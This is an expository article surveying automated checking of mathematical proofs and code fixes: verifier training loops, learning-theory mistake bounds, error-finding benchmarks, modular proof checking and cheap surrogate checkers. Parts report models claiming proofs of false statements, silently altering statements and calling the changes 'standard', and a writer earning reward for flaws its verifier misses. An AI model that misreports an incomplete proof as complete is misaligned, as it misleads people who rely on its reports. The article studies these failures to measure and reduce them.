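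As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs harder training examples. DeepSeek eventually labelled these automatically:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent critiques of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines every critique that reports a flaw *m* times, and a majority of those examinations has to confirm the flaw.
3. If at least *k* of the critiques with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score. If no critique reports a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. Otherwise DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

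In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. It does have the weakness of all repeated checks, though. If every critique misses a flaw, the proof gets a 1, and the verifier learns to accept similar proofs. (The writer, in turn, earns full marks for flaws that the verifier misses.)

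For the hardest problems, the system started from 64 proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each, and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds of revision. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. According to Shao and colleagues, all the fully solved problems passed the 64 checks, and the writer usually identified the real flaws in its proofs of the others. This is good evidence that the verifier works on competition proofs, but those proofs are much shorter than the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release.

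### How many mistakes it takes to learn

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematically how step-level verifiers can be learned. The verifier reads the problem and the first few steps of an argument, and checks whether the last of those steps is correct, assuming the earlier ones are. It accepts the argument if every step passes. Otherwise it reports the first step that fails, and an expert then reveals where the first error really is. Reporting an error too late or not at all counts as a false acceptance, and reporting one too early counts as a false rejection.

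The theory assumes that the problem and the preceding steps contain enough information to judge each step. It also assumes that the learner chooses from a set *H* of possible verifiers, one of which always agrees with the expert.

Suppose *H* contains a million verifiers. The learner can follow the majority of those that have not yet been wrong. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining verifiers are eliminated, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many arguments it sees. If it must never accept a bad step, it has to reject every step that any remaining verifier rejects. A mistake may then eliminate only one verifier, so in the worst case the learner makes 999,999 false rejections before it finds the correct verifier.

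Tolerating a few false acceptances helps enormously. If the learner may make *k* of them, its total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest *m* for which

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *k* + 1) ≤ |*H*|

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things out of *m*. For a million verifiers this gives:

| False acceptances allowed | Upper limit on all mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
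| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| No limit | 19 |

The set of possible neural networks is far larger than a million, but Balcan and colleagues define a quantity, the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, that gives the exact limit for infinite sets too.

They then pair the verifier with a weak writer. Suppose that from any correct beginning, the writer has at least a 10 percent chance of producing a correct next step. Without the verifier, its guaranteed chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is 0.1¹⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. With a perfect verifier and up to 115 attempts per step, the chance is above 99 percent. If every attempt at a step fails, the system answers "I don't know".

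A learned verifier can make mistakes, but the theorem limits how often the system produces a wrong argument for a new problem. The limit depends on how many false acceptances the verifier can make while it learns, and it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training problems. It applies to entire arguments, so it has no factor of (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The difficult part is now the training, which requires an expert to find the first bad step in each long argument without ever being wrong.

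Balcan and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, it is not enough to train a verifier on a perfect verifier's interactions with the writer. If the learned verifier wrongly rejects a step, the writer may produce one that it would never have produced with the perfect verifier, and the learned verifier has not been trained on the errors that follow. It needs corrections on arguments that its own decisions helped to produce. DeepSeek's loop is loosely similar, since each round trains the verifier on proofs from the latest writer.

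### Where research arguments strain the theory

Judging a step from the preceding text is hard when that text is 200 pages long. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) discusses a First Proof question about smoothing a surface with corners. A model correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner, but never checked that these local solutions fit together where they overlap. A verifier could still reject the step that combines them, so the example doesn't contradict the theory's assumption, but the verifier would have to notice a condition that the text never states.

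A proof can also fail because it relies on an unjustified premise. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for three First Proof questions. All eight relied on at least one important claim without justification, often calling it a "fundamental result" or "standard argument". One such claim was false, and the rest of the proof followed correctly from it. A tool that searched for telltale phrases and asked a model about each one caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, Gemini had mostly applied a real theorem or method in a setting where it does not hold. The sample is small and the model is mid-range, but the results show why a verifier may need to know the literature as well as the argument.

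The theory's least realistic assumption is probably that the expert never makes mistakes. Mathematicians can overlook errors for years, and they may disagree about whether a gap is acceptable. The theory also gives the learner only the location of the first error. Kong and colleagues had their experts mark errors throughout each proof, because the first is often a trivial slip while a later one is fatal. Finally, the theory requires the weak writer to be able to continue from any correct beginning, but in research many correct beginnings lead nowhere.

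### Finding errors in research papers

MathErrataBench tests whether models can find errors that mathematicians made in their papers. The K2 Team, at a university in Abu Dhabi, describes it in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models. The benchmark contains 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. Most are known because the authors corrected them in a later version. A model receives the full source text of the earlier version and returns a list of issues, with the location, severity and explanation of each. Another model checks which of the known issues the list contains.

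GPT-6 Astra did best of 11 models, with a recall of 77 percent, and found 45 of the 47 serious issues. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the open model GLM-5.3 each found between 51 and 55 percent. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions of published papers, and no model found more than about 21 percent. Progress has evidently been fast, although the two sets of papers are too different to compare directly.

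The more errors a paper contains, the more likely a model is to miss at least one. GPT-6 Astra had a 77 percent chance of finding each known issue, and papers had an average of 3.6 known issues, so one would expect it to find them all in about 40 percent of papers. It did so in 46 percent. The share fell to 12 percent when it also had to describe every issue correctly, including its severity.

Some kinds of error were much harder to find than others:

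| Kind of issue | Number | Found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated premise | 173 | 44% |
| Text claims more than the paper shows | 131 | 35% |
| Theorem claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
| Other false statement | 35 | 32% |

In one paper, for example, the text described a method as converging faster than linearly, but the analysis proved only a linear rate. Together, the 11 models missed 72 issues, 21 of which were exaggerations in the text.

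The benchmark measures recall but not precision, because a report that matches no known issue may still be right. This favours models that report many issues. GPT-6 Astra listed about 15 per paper, while the others listed between 2 and 7. Its roughly 3,000 reports covered 555 known issues, so its precision could be as low as 19 percent or far higher. Low precision may not bother an author who has time to read 15 comments, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to accept or reject papers automatically.

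### Claiming to prove what is false

Checking takes much less work if a model reports when it has no proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses BrokenArXiv to test whether models do this, by giving them false statements to prove. Since August 2026, the statements have come from conjectures and predictions that recent papers refuted. Models can run programs but have no internet access, so they cannot look up the refutations.

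A model gets 0 points for claiming to prove the false statement, 1 for proving a different statement without saying so, 2 for openly changing the statement or admitting that it has no complete proof, and 3 for pointing out that the statement is false. A model that always admitted that it had no complete proof would score 66.7 percent.

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86% | 83% | 80% |
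| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 77% | 78% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54% | 50% | 40% |

A score of 40 percent is possible only if at least four in ten responses earned 0 or 1. Gemini 4 Argon must therefore have claimed to prove the false statement, or an altered version of it, in at least 40 percent of its October responses. Altered versions are easy to overlook because models sometimes add an assumption or reinterpret a term and call the change "standard".

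GPT-6 Astra did not claim to have proved the false statement in any of its 168 responses to the August edition of BrokenArXiv. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and wrote in the other 91 that it could not prove it. This is a large improvement since March, when models regularly claimed such proofs. BrokenArXiv uses only false statements, so any claimed proof is known to be wrong without being checked. It therefore does not measure how often a model writes a faulty proof of a *true* statement, as in the odd-number example.

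### Why long inputs lower accuracy

To check a step, a verifier has to find what the step depends on. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested this ability by giving a model a list of facts and simple rules and asking whether a given statement follows from them. A question's depth is the number of rules in the longest chain that leads to the answer, so a question of depth 0 only requires looking up a fact.

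In the main test, deeper questions came with longer lists. The researchers separated the two effects for four open models by asking questions of different depths about the same list:

| Depth | Tokens in main test | Accuracy in main test | Accuracy with about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99% | 86% |
| 4 | 351 | 98% | 77% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 70% | 68% |

Longer text alone lowered accuracy at looking up a single fact from 99 to 86 percent. At a fixed length, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered accuracy by another 17 points. A longer text gives the model more to search, and a deeper question needs more successful searches. Guessing would be right half the time, so 68 percent is a poor result. Even GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models in the main test, fell to 67 percent at depth 20, although the lists were far shorter than the maximum input it accepts.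 An ordinary logic program solves the largest of these problems in half a second.

The typical mistake was to say that a necessary fact was missing when it was in the list. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this for 97 of the 100 provable statements. A proof checker with the same weakness would reject valid steps because it overlooked the facts that support them. Even when a model answered correctly, its explanation was often wrong. GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 statements unprovable but named the missing fact in only 34 cases.

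*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that long inputs also affect the simpler task of checking facts. Models were usually less accurate with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of text than with 2,000, even though the text contained the evidence, but accuracy did not fall steadily for every model. Length had less effect on the best proof checkers that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested, perhaps because a written proof lays out the steps that the models in the Prolog test had to find for themselves.

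A checker may be more accurate when it has less to judge at once. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares an agent that checks individual steps with three simpler pipelines on 21 proofs. The agent found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. The simpler pipelines repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and rejected valid ones over gaps that did not exist. The agent also had to confirm each flaw before reporting it, so its advantage may not come entirely from checking individual steps.

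## Splitting an argument into parts and checking each part

The agent that checked 21 research proofs may owe much of its success simply to reading in small pieces. It had to write out the assumptions and outside theorems behind every step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* also had the same underlying model, Codex 5.4, judge the proofs one sentence at a time without this bookkeeping. These are the averages over three trials:

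| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Whole proof, Codex 5.4 | 7.3 | 8 |
| One sentence at a time, Codex 5.4 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent with written-out steps, Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 |

Both ways of splitting gave the right verdict on 18 of the 21 proofs, compared with 16 for the better whole-proof check, but a difference of two proofs is weak evidence that splitting helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when it was given each proof whole and told to find flaws or gaps, although it may have seen these problems discussed during training. Larger tests show more clearly when splitting helps.

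### Rejecting a proof on a single objection

Splitting a proof into parts requires a rule for combining the verdicts on those parts. Since one bad step can invalidate the whole proof, the obvious rule is to reject it if any check finds an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule in three ways. The first checks the whole proof repeatedly. The second shows the model the whole proof but directs it to a few lines at a time. The third, which is the most efficient, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

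Majority voting made almost no difference in their tests, because most runs miss a subtle error. If each of seven independent runs has a 30 percent chance of detecting the error, at least one run will detect it 92 percent of the time, but a majority will detect it only 13 percent of the time.

The halving method also produces more false rejections. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5 mini rejected about 66 percent of the flawed solutions in a single pass and 82 percent with the halving method, but its false rejections rose from 8 to 15 percent.

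However, some of these rejections were justified. Huang and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a solution that the human graders considered correct. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed in nine cases and a minor error in another nine. Its objections in the other two were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The rule therefore suits a checker that misses some errors but rarely reports false ones.

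### Rewriting a proof as modules

Cutting a proof every few lines can separate a claim from the assumptions it needs. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, instead have a language model rewrite the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, all in ordinary mathematical language. The faulty argument that 8 divides *n*² − 1 for every odd *n* could become:

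| Module | Premises | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 | *n* is odd | *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are even | The neighbours of an odd number are even |
| Lemma 2 | *a* and *b* are even | *ab* is a multiple of 8 | None given |
| Theorem | *n* is odd | *n*² − 1 is a multiple of 8 | Factor *n*² − 1 and apply Lemmas 1 and 2 |

Two graphs link the modules. The dependency graph must not contain a loop, since a loop would make the argument circular. The other shows which premises each module inherits. If a section begins with "let *n* be odd", every lemma in it inherits that premise. A module can have only one parent in this second graph, so it can't inherit conflicting premises from two places.

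The whole procedure has four stages:

1. **Translation.** A model rewrites the proof, with instructions not to repair anything. Further calls compare the modules with the original and send discrepancies back for correction. For competition proofs the model gets three attempts. If problems remain after the third, the procedure continues anyway.
2. **Module checks.** A separate call checks each module. It sees the module, its inherited premises and the statements of the modules it cites. It assumes that the cited conclusions are true, but must confirm that their premises hold where the module uses them.
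3. **Calibration.** Another call, the calibrator, compares all the reported errors with the original proof. It discards objections that apply only to the rewritten version, and gives a verdict at whatever level of strictness the user has chosen.
4. **Repetition.** The procedure runs *k* times, and a single rejection is enough to reject the proof.

In the example, the check of Lemma 2 should fail because 2 × 6 = 12. The check of the theorem should succeed because it assumes Lemma 2 is true.

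Barkallah and colleagues describe an error in a machine-written solution to problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. One lemma showed that a set *S* of numbers cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero elements of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the earlier statement but not the later one. When the checker examined the later lemma in the rewritten proof, it had both statements side by side and detected the difference.

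Their theorem explains why modules might help with very long arguments. Suppose that no premise, conclusion or proof in any module is longer than *L*, and that premises pass down through at most *D* levels. Then a check of one module needs to read at most

*c* × *L* × (*L* + *D* + 1)

characters, where *c* is a constant that depends on the checking method. The number of modules, *n*, does not appear in the formula. With texts of up to 1,000 characters, three levels of inherited premises and five cited modules, one check reads on the order of 10,000 characters, whether the argument has ten modules or ten thousand. Checking the whole argument takes *n* such calls.

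This should help because models make more mistakes with longer inputs, as the Prolog tests showed. But the theorem limits only how much text each call has to process, not how often a call gives the wrong answer. It also assumes that a faithful rewriting with short modules already exists.

### Tests on competition proofs and research papers

The first test used the benchmark from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which contains 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and specialists spent more than 500 hours labelling their 1,860 steps. The specialists counted a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier error, so many of the 780 incorrect steps introduced no new mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct.

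The checkers' scores in tests by Pandit and colleagues imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps but found only 14 percent of the incorrect ones, while GPT-5 accepted about 94 percent of the correct steps and found 79 percent of the incorrect ones.

Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini for both Pseudo-Formalization and a baseline that judged each solution as a whole. After eight runs, both methods had found around 90 percent of the incorrect steps, but Pseudo-Formalization raised 28 percent fewer false alarms per proof than the baseline.

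The research mathematics test set contains 100 papers whose authors later announced a correction to a particular lemma, theorem or proposition, with 109 known errors in total. Pseudo-Formalization found more of these errors than the baseline at every number of runs, but both methods still missed roughly 40 percent after eight runs. A report counted as a hit if it named the right result or a step inside it, even if it gave the wrong reason, so true recall may be lower. As with MathErrataBench, precision may be higher than measured.

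The most demanding test used the second batch of First Proof problems, which were ten unpublished research problems. In June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected 39 solutions from four AI systems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Two or three specialists refereed each solution, and the organizers used their reports to grade it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The referees often found that solutions were meticulous on the routine parts but hasty on the hardest step, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result.

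Barkallah and colleagues excluded one system whose proofs had very many errors, and kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed. Three were flawless, and the other 13 contained 24 distinct errors. This time the checker also had to give the right reason. With GPT-5.5 and a single run, Pseudo-Formalization found 66 percent of the errors (about 16) with 77 percent precision, while the baseline found 54 percent (about 13) with 76 percent precision. Another model decided which reports matched which errors, and the researchers disagreed with two of the eight matches they reviewed. The advantage is therefore plausible but uncertain. Further runs raised Pseudo-Formalization's recall to 71 percent but barely changed the baseline's, which suggests that the baseline kept missing the same errors.

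The researchers also removed parts of the procedure one at a time on Hard2Verify:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No comparison with the original | Slightly worse, and about a quarter cheaper |
| Rewritten proof checked in one call | Worse than the full procedure, better than the baseline |
| No judgement by the calibrator | Worse than the baseline |
| Original steps checked one at a time, with the full solution visible | Fewer false alarms, but many more missed errors |
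| Original steps checked one at a time, without the full solution | Worse still on both counts |

Checking the original steps separately, with the full solution visible, took about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as the baseline found in one call. Splitting alone therefore seems not to have produced the gain. However, reading one sentence at a time did help on the 21 research proofs, so the effect of splitting may depend on the model, the prompt and the kind of proof.

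The calibrator made the biggest difference, which means many objections to the modules were not valid objections to the original proof. One run of the full procedure cost about 17 cents per competition solution and 97 cents per research paper, roughly nine and ten times as much as the baseline, respectively.

### Proposing errors, then testing them

If so much depends on telling real errors from imagined ones, it makes sense to treat this as a separate task. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does so with a system called OSVerify. A model divides the solution into two parts at a natural boundary and then divides each part again, which gives up to seven overlapping sections, including the whole. For each section, the model receives the full problem and solution but focuses on that section and lists possible errors. This stage is meant to find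 as many errors as possible, even if it also raises many false alarms.

A validator then considers one proposed error at a time, again with the full solution in view. It decides that the error is not real, that it is minor, or that it invalidates the solution. After 16 such votes on each error, the solution gets the score

score = highest share of "invalidates" votes for any proposed error

and OSVerify rejects it if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A high threshold protects valid solutions, while a low one catches more invalid ones. Nie and colleagues first fix the share of valid solutions they are prepared to lose, and then reject as many invalid ones as they can within that limit. The table gives the share of invalid proofs rejected when gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model, did the checking. "Voting" means 16 judgements of the whole solution, also with an adjustable threshold.

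| Proofs | Method | No false rejections | At most 5% | At most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | Voting | 0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| | OSVerify | 0% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
| | OSVerify, trained validator | 85.8% | 89.6% | 92.3% |
| Hard2Verify | Voting | 60.9% | 69.2% | 75.6% |
| | OSVerify | 83.2% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| | OSVerify, trained validator | 82.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | Voting | 29.5% | 35.9% | 48.8% |
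| | OSVerify | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| | OSVerify, trained validator | 57.8% | 62.3% | 62.7% |

The validator was trained on 1,687 proposed errors with known verdicts. It helped most on the Putnam proofs, which resemble part of its training data, but it also helped on First Proof, which was not in that data.

With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution and a 5 percent limit on false rejections, the best OSVerify setting rejected 86 percent of the invalid solutions and voting rejected 41 percent, so OSVerify's advantage does not come only from using more computing power. The two approaches to splitting can also be combined. When Nie and colleagues gave their validator the errors that Pseudo-Formalization reported on Hard2Verify, it could reject 94 percent of invalid solutions at the 5 percent limit.

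The percentages in the table are imprecise because the three sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs. A 5 percent limit therefore allows two false rejections in the Putnam set and one in each of the others. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold after seeing the results on the same proofs. In a fairer trial, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, aiming for at most 5 percent false rejections. OSVerify then rejected 78 percent of the invalid test solutions and 4 percent of the valid ones, while voting could not reject any solutions.

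In that trial, OSVerify rejected a solution for a single error, but only if all 16 of the validator's votes confirmed that error. The plain pessimistic rule, which rejects a solution if any of 16 judgements goes against it, rejected more than 10 percent of the valid proofs in the Putnam and First Proof sets.

With limits this tight, mistakes in the labels matter too. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and concluded that 5 of the 42 solutions labelled valid were wrong. Scored against the original labels, a perfect checker would have had a false-rejection rate of 12 percent. One of the five is about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It includes the claim that every cut inside the large rectangle runs all the way across. A wide rectangle on top of two squares is a counterexample, because the cut between the squares stops halfway up.

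### How many expert reviews a valid result costs

These rejection rates translate directly into work for experts. Suppose that a share *p* of all candidate proofs is valid, and that a checker wrongly rejects a share *f* of the valid ones and correctly rejects a share *r* of the invalid ones. Experts review everything that passes. Out of *N* candidates, *Np*(1 − *f*) valid ones and *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) invalid ones reach them. Dividing the total by the number of valid ones gives

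reviews per valid result = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

Take 1,000 candidates, of which 2 percent are valid, and a checker with 5 percent false rejections. Of the 20 valid candidates, 19 pass.

| Invalid candidates rejected | Invalid candidates that pass | Total reviews | Reviews per valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 980 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 60% | 392 | 411 | 22 |
| 90% | 98 | 117 | 6 |
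| 99% | 9.8 | 28.8 | 1.5 |

Going from 60 to 90 percent cuts the work by almost three quarters. At the First Proof rates in the earlier table and with the 5 percent limit, an expert would need about 34 reviews per valid result with voting, 23 with OSVerify and 20 with the trained validator.

False rejections hardly affect the number of reviews per valid result. If the checker with *r* = 90 percent rejected half of the valid candidates instead of 5 percent, that number would rise only from 6 to 11, but nine more of the 20 discoveries would be lost. This is a good reason to limit false rejections separately instead of only minimizing the number of reviews.

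A checker also saves less reviewing when valid proofs are common. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that five systems passed on 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026. At that overall pass rate of 46 percent, reviewing every proof takes 2.2 reviews per valid result. A checker that rejects 90 percent of the invalid proofs and 5 percent of the valid ones would lower this to 1.1.

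The formula treats all reviews as equal and assumes that experts are always right. Both assumptions are probably too optimistic, because the wrong proofs that pass a good checker are likely to be the ones experts take longest to refute.

### Mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each announcing a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after revision. OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers had missed the mistake, as had other AI models in 12 rounds of review.

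This is impressive refereeing, but rejecting every paper with a confirmed mistake would have discarded 11 whose main results could be saved. The validator's distinction between minor and invalidating errors is therefore important, but which errors count as minor depends on what the reader needs. Someone who plans to cite a lemma needs to know about a mistake in it even if the main theorem survives. Finding at least one mistake in every paper also doesn't show how many others OSVerify missed.

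### Errors that splitting can miss or create

A translation can hide an error by repairing it. In the example above, a model might write Lemma 2 as "if *a* and *b* are *consecutive* even numbers, then *ab* is a multiple of 8". This lemma is true, and every module would pass even though the original argument contains a false step. Pseudo-Formalization compares the modules with the original to prevent this, but a language model makes that comparison too.

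The calibrator is better placed to catch the opposite mistake, in which the translation introduces an error, because it can check the reported passage against the original and dismiss the report. When the translation silently repairs an error, there is no report to check. On competition proofs the calibrator could still report errors that it noticed itself, but in the First Proof test it was instructed not to do so in modules that no check had flagged. OSVerify avoids the problem by leaving the solution's wording unchanged.

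Other errors occur in combining the parts. The proof about smoothing a surface made every local construction correctly but never showed that the constructions fit together. A proof by cases can also handle each of its cases correctly but leave one out. A checker can find such errors only by examining the step that combines the parts, and it must look for omissions as well as mistakes in the text. One of the five relabelled Hard2Verify solutions omitted the proof of an upper bound, which was half of the required argument, but the original annotators had accepted the solution.

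Both systems include some check for this. Pseudo-Formalization puts the final theorem in its own module, and in the First Proof test an extra call compared that theorem with the original problem. In OSVerify, only the call that examines the whole solution may report that the solution is incomplete, because any smaller section would look incomplete by itself.

False alarms increase with the number of parts, just as they do with the number of steps. Pseudo-Formalization divided the Hard2Verify solutions into about ten modules each. If a module check wrongly rejected 1 percent of valid modules, independently each time, a valid ten-module proof would have a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm in one run and a 55 percent chance across eight runs. In a much longer argument, the calibrator or validator would have to dismiss nearly all of these alarms without also dismissing real errors.

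Repeated votes can remove random false alarms, but not those caused by a shared misunderstanding. The agent with written-out steps rejected the same three valid proofs in all three trials because it lacked knowledge of conventions that specialists leave unstated. One proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated definition allowed those entries to be zero, but specialists take it for granted that they are positive. Without that knowledge, a validator could reject the proof by 16 votes to 0.

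## Cheap surrogates for expensive checkers

A surrogate checker learns from a sample of an expensive checker's verdicts to predict that checker's verdicts on new arguments. If the expensive checker is sometimes wrong, the surrogate learns its mistakes. If the sample is unbalanced, the surrogate may learn a shortcut that works only on that sample. If the new arguments differ from those in the sample, good test results may not carry over to them.

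Materials scientists use surrogates to search for new crystals. Deciding whether a crystal is stable takes a slow quantum-mechanical calculation of its energy, so they first estimate the energies with a machine-learned model and run the calculation only on promising candidates. In *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023), the best models found stable crystals up to six times as fast as random selection. But a model with a low average error can still accept many unstable crystals, because a tiny error in the energy is enough to misclassify a crystal close to the boundary between stable and unstable.

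### Predicting what code would do

Programmers check a bug fix by running tests, which first requires installing the project and everything it depends on. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model to predict the test result without running the code. The model receives the bug report, a known correct fix and the candidate fix. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. Separate agents search the project's files for answers, which the model uses to give the candidate fix a score between 0 and 1. The model learned from fixes for about 3,700 bugs, with the fixes labelled by running real tests.

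Given a random correct fix and a random incorrect one, Dockerless scores the correct one higher 81 percent of the time on one benchmark and 72 percent on another that covers more programming languages. That is too unreliable for accepting a single fix, but it was good enough for choosing training data. Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless to pick the best 4,000 of 16,000 recorded coding sessions. A model trained on these solved 60.6 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, compared with 58.2 percent for a model trained on 4,000 random sessions and 60.0 percent for one trained on 4,000 sessions collected in fully installed projects.

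A surrogate can also work without training, and people then need the sample of verdicts only to measure how good it is. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether pairs of fixes would give the same test results. One pair concerned the web framework Django, which has to shorten the year 476 to "76". Both fixes seem to do this, and the model at first called them equivalent. When it had to fill in a template tracing what happens in every test, it looked up the function `format` and found that Django had replaced Python's usual version with one that expects a date, so one of the fixes would crash.

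The template raised accuracy on 170 difficult pairs from 78 to 89 percent. The model still called 17 percent of the non-equivalent pairs equivalent, often because it had not followed every path through the code. It judged 93 percent of 200 randomly chosen fixes correctly when comparing each with a known correct fix. Having that fix probably helped, as the reference proofs do in TCS-BENCH.

### How LeanPRM turns Lean's verdicts into training data

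Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, built a surrogate for Lean that reads ordinary prose. Their procedure has four stages:

1. **Writing.** Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 4.8 receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step consists of a sentence of prose and the matching Lean code. The model gets one attempt and never sees Lean's response, because it would otherwise repair the mistakes that the surrogate needs to learn from.
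2. **Checking.** Lean checks the code. Every step before the first failure counts as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. **Sorting.** Another model reads Lean's error message and decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. It may repair faulty code once, without changing the mathematics. It also discards proofs whose prose and code disagree.
4. **Training.** A small model, Qwen3-4B, reads only the theorem and the prose, and learns to predict the labels.

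This produced 10,634 usable proofs from about 17,800 theorems, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory, without any labelling by hand. The proofs contain 152,005 labelled steps, or about 14 each; 6,370 proofs are correct and 4,264 contain an error.

During training, the small model labels every step and gives an overall verdict. It earns

reward = 0.7 × *R*_step + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

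For a proof with an error, *R*_step is the share of correct steps that the model labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the proof has no correct steps, the first share counts as 1. For a proof without errors, *R*_step is 1 if the model accepts every step, and 0 otherwise.

Take the four-step argument that 8 is the largest number dividing *n*² − 1 for every odd *n*. Step 3 was false, so LeanPRM would count steps 3 and 4 as incorrect:

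| Steps labelled incorrect | *R*_step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 only | 1 × ½ = ½ | 0.65 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | ½ × 1 = ½ | 0.65 |
| All four | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The multiplication keeps the model from getting a high reward by giving every step the same label. The second row shows a drawback of the labels, since a model that flags only the step with the mistake loses a third of the reward. LeanPRM assumes that every step in a proof depends on all earlier ones, so the labels cannot show which later steps are still valid after an error.

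### Lean's labels against human labels

For comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same model for just as long on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in short mathematical solutions. They also tested four commercial models with prompting but no training.

| Checker | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
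| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

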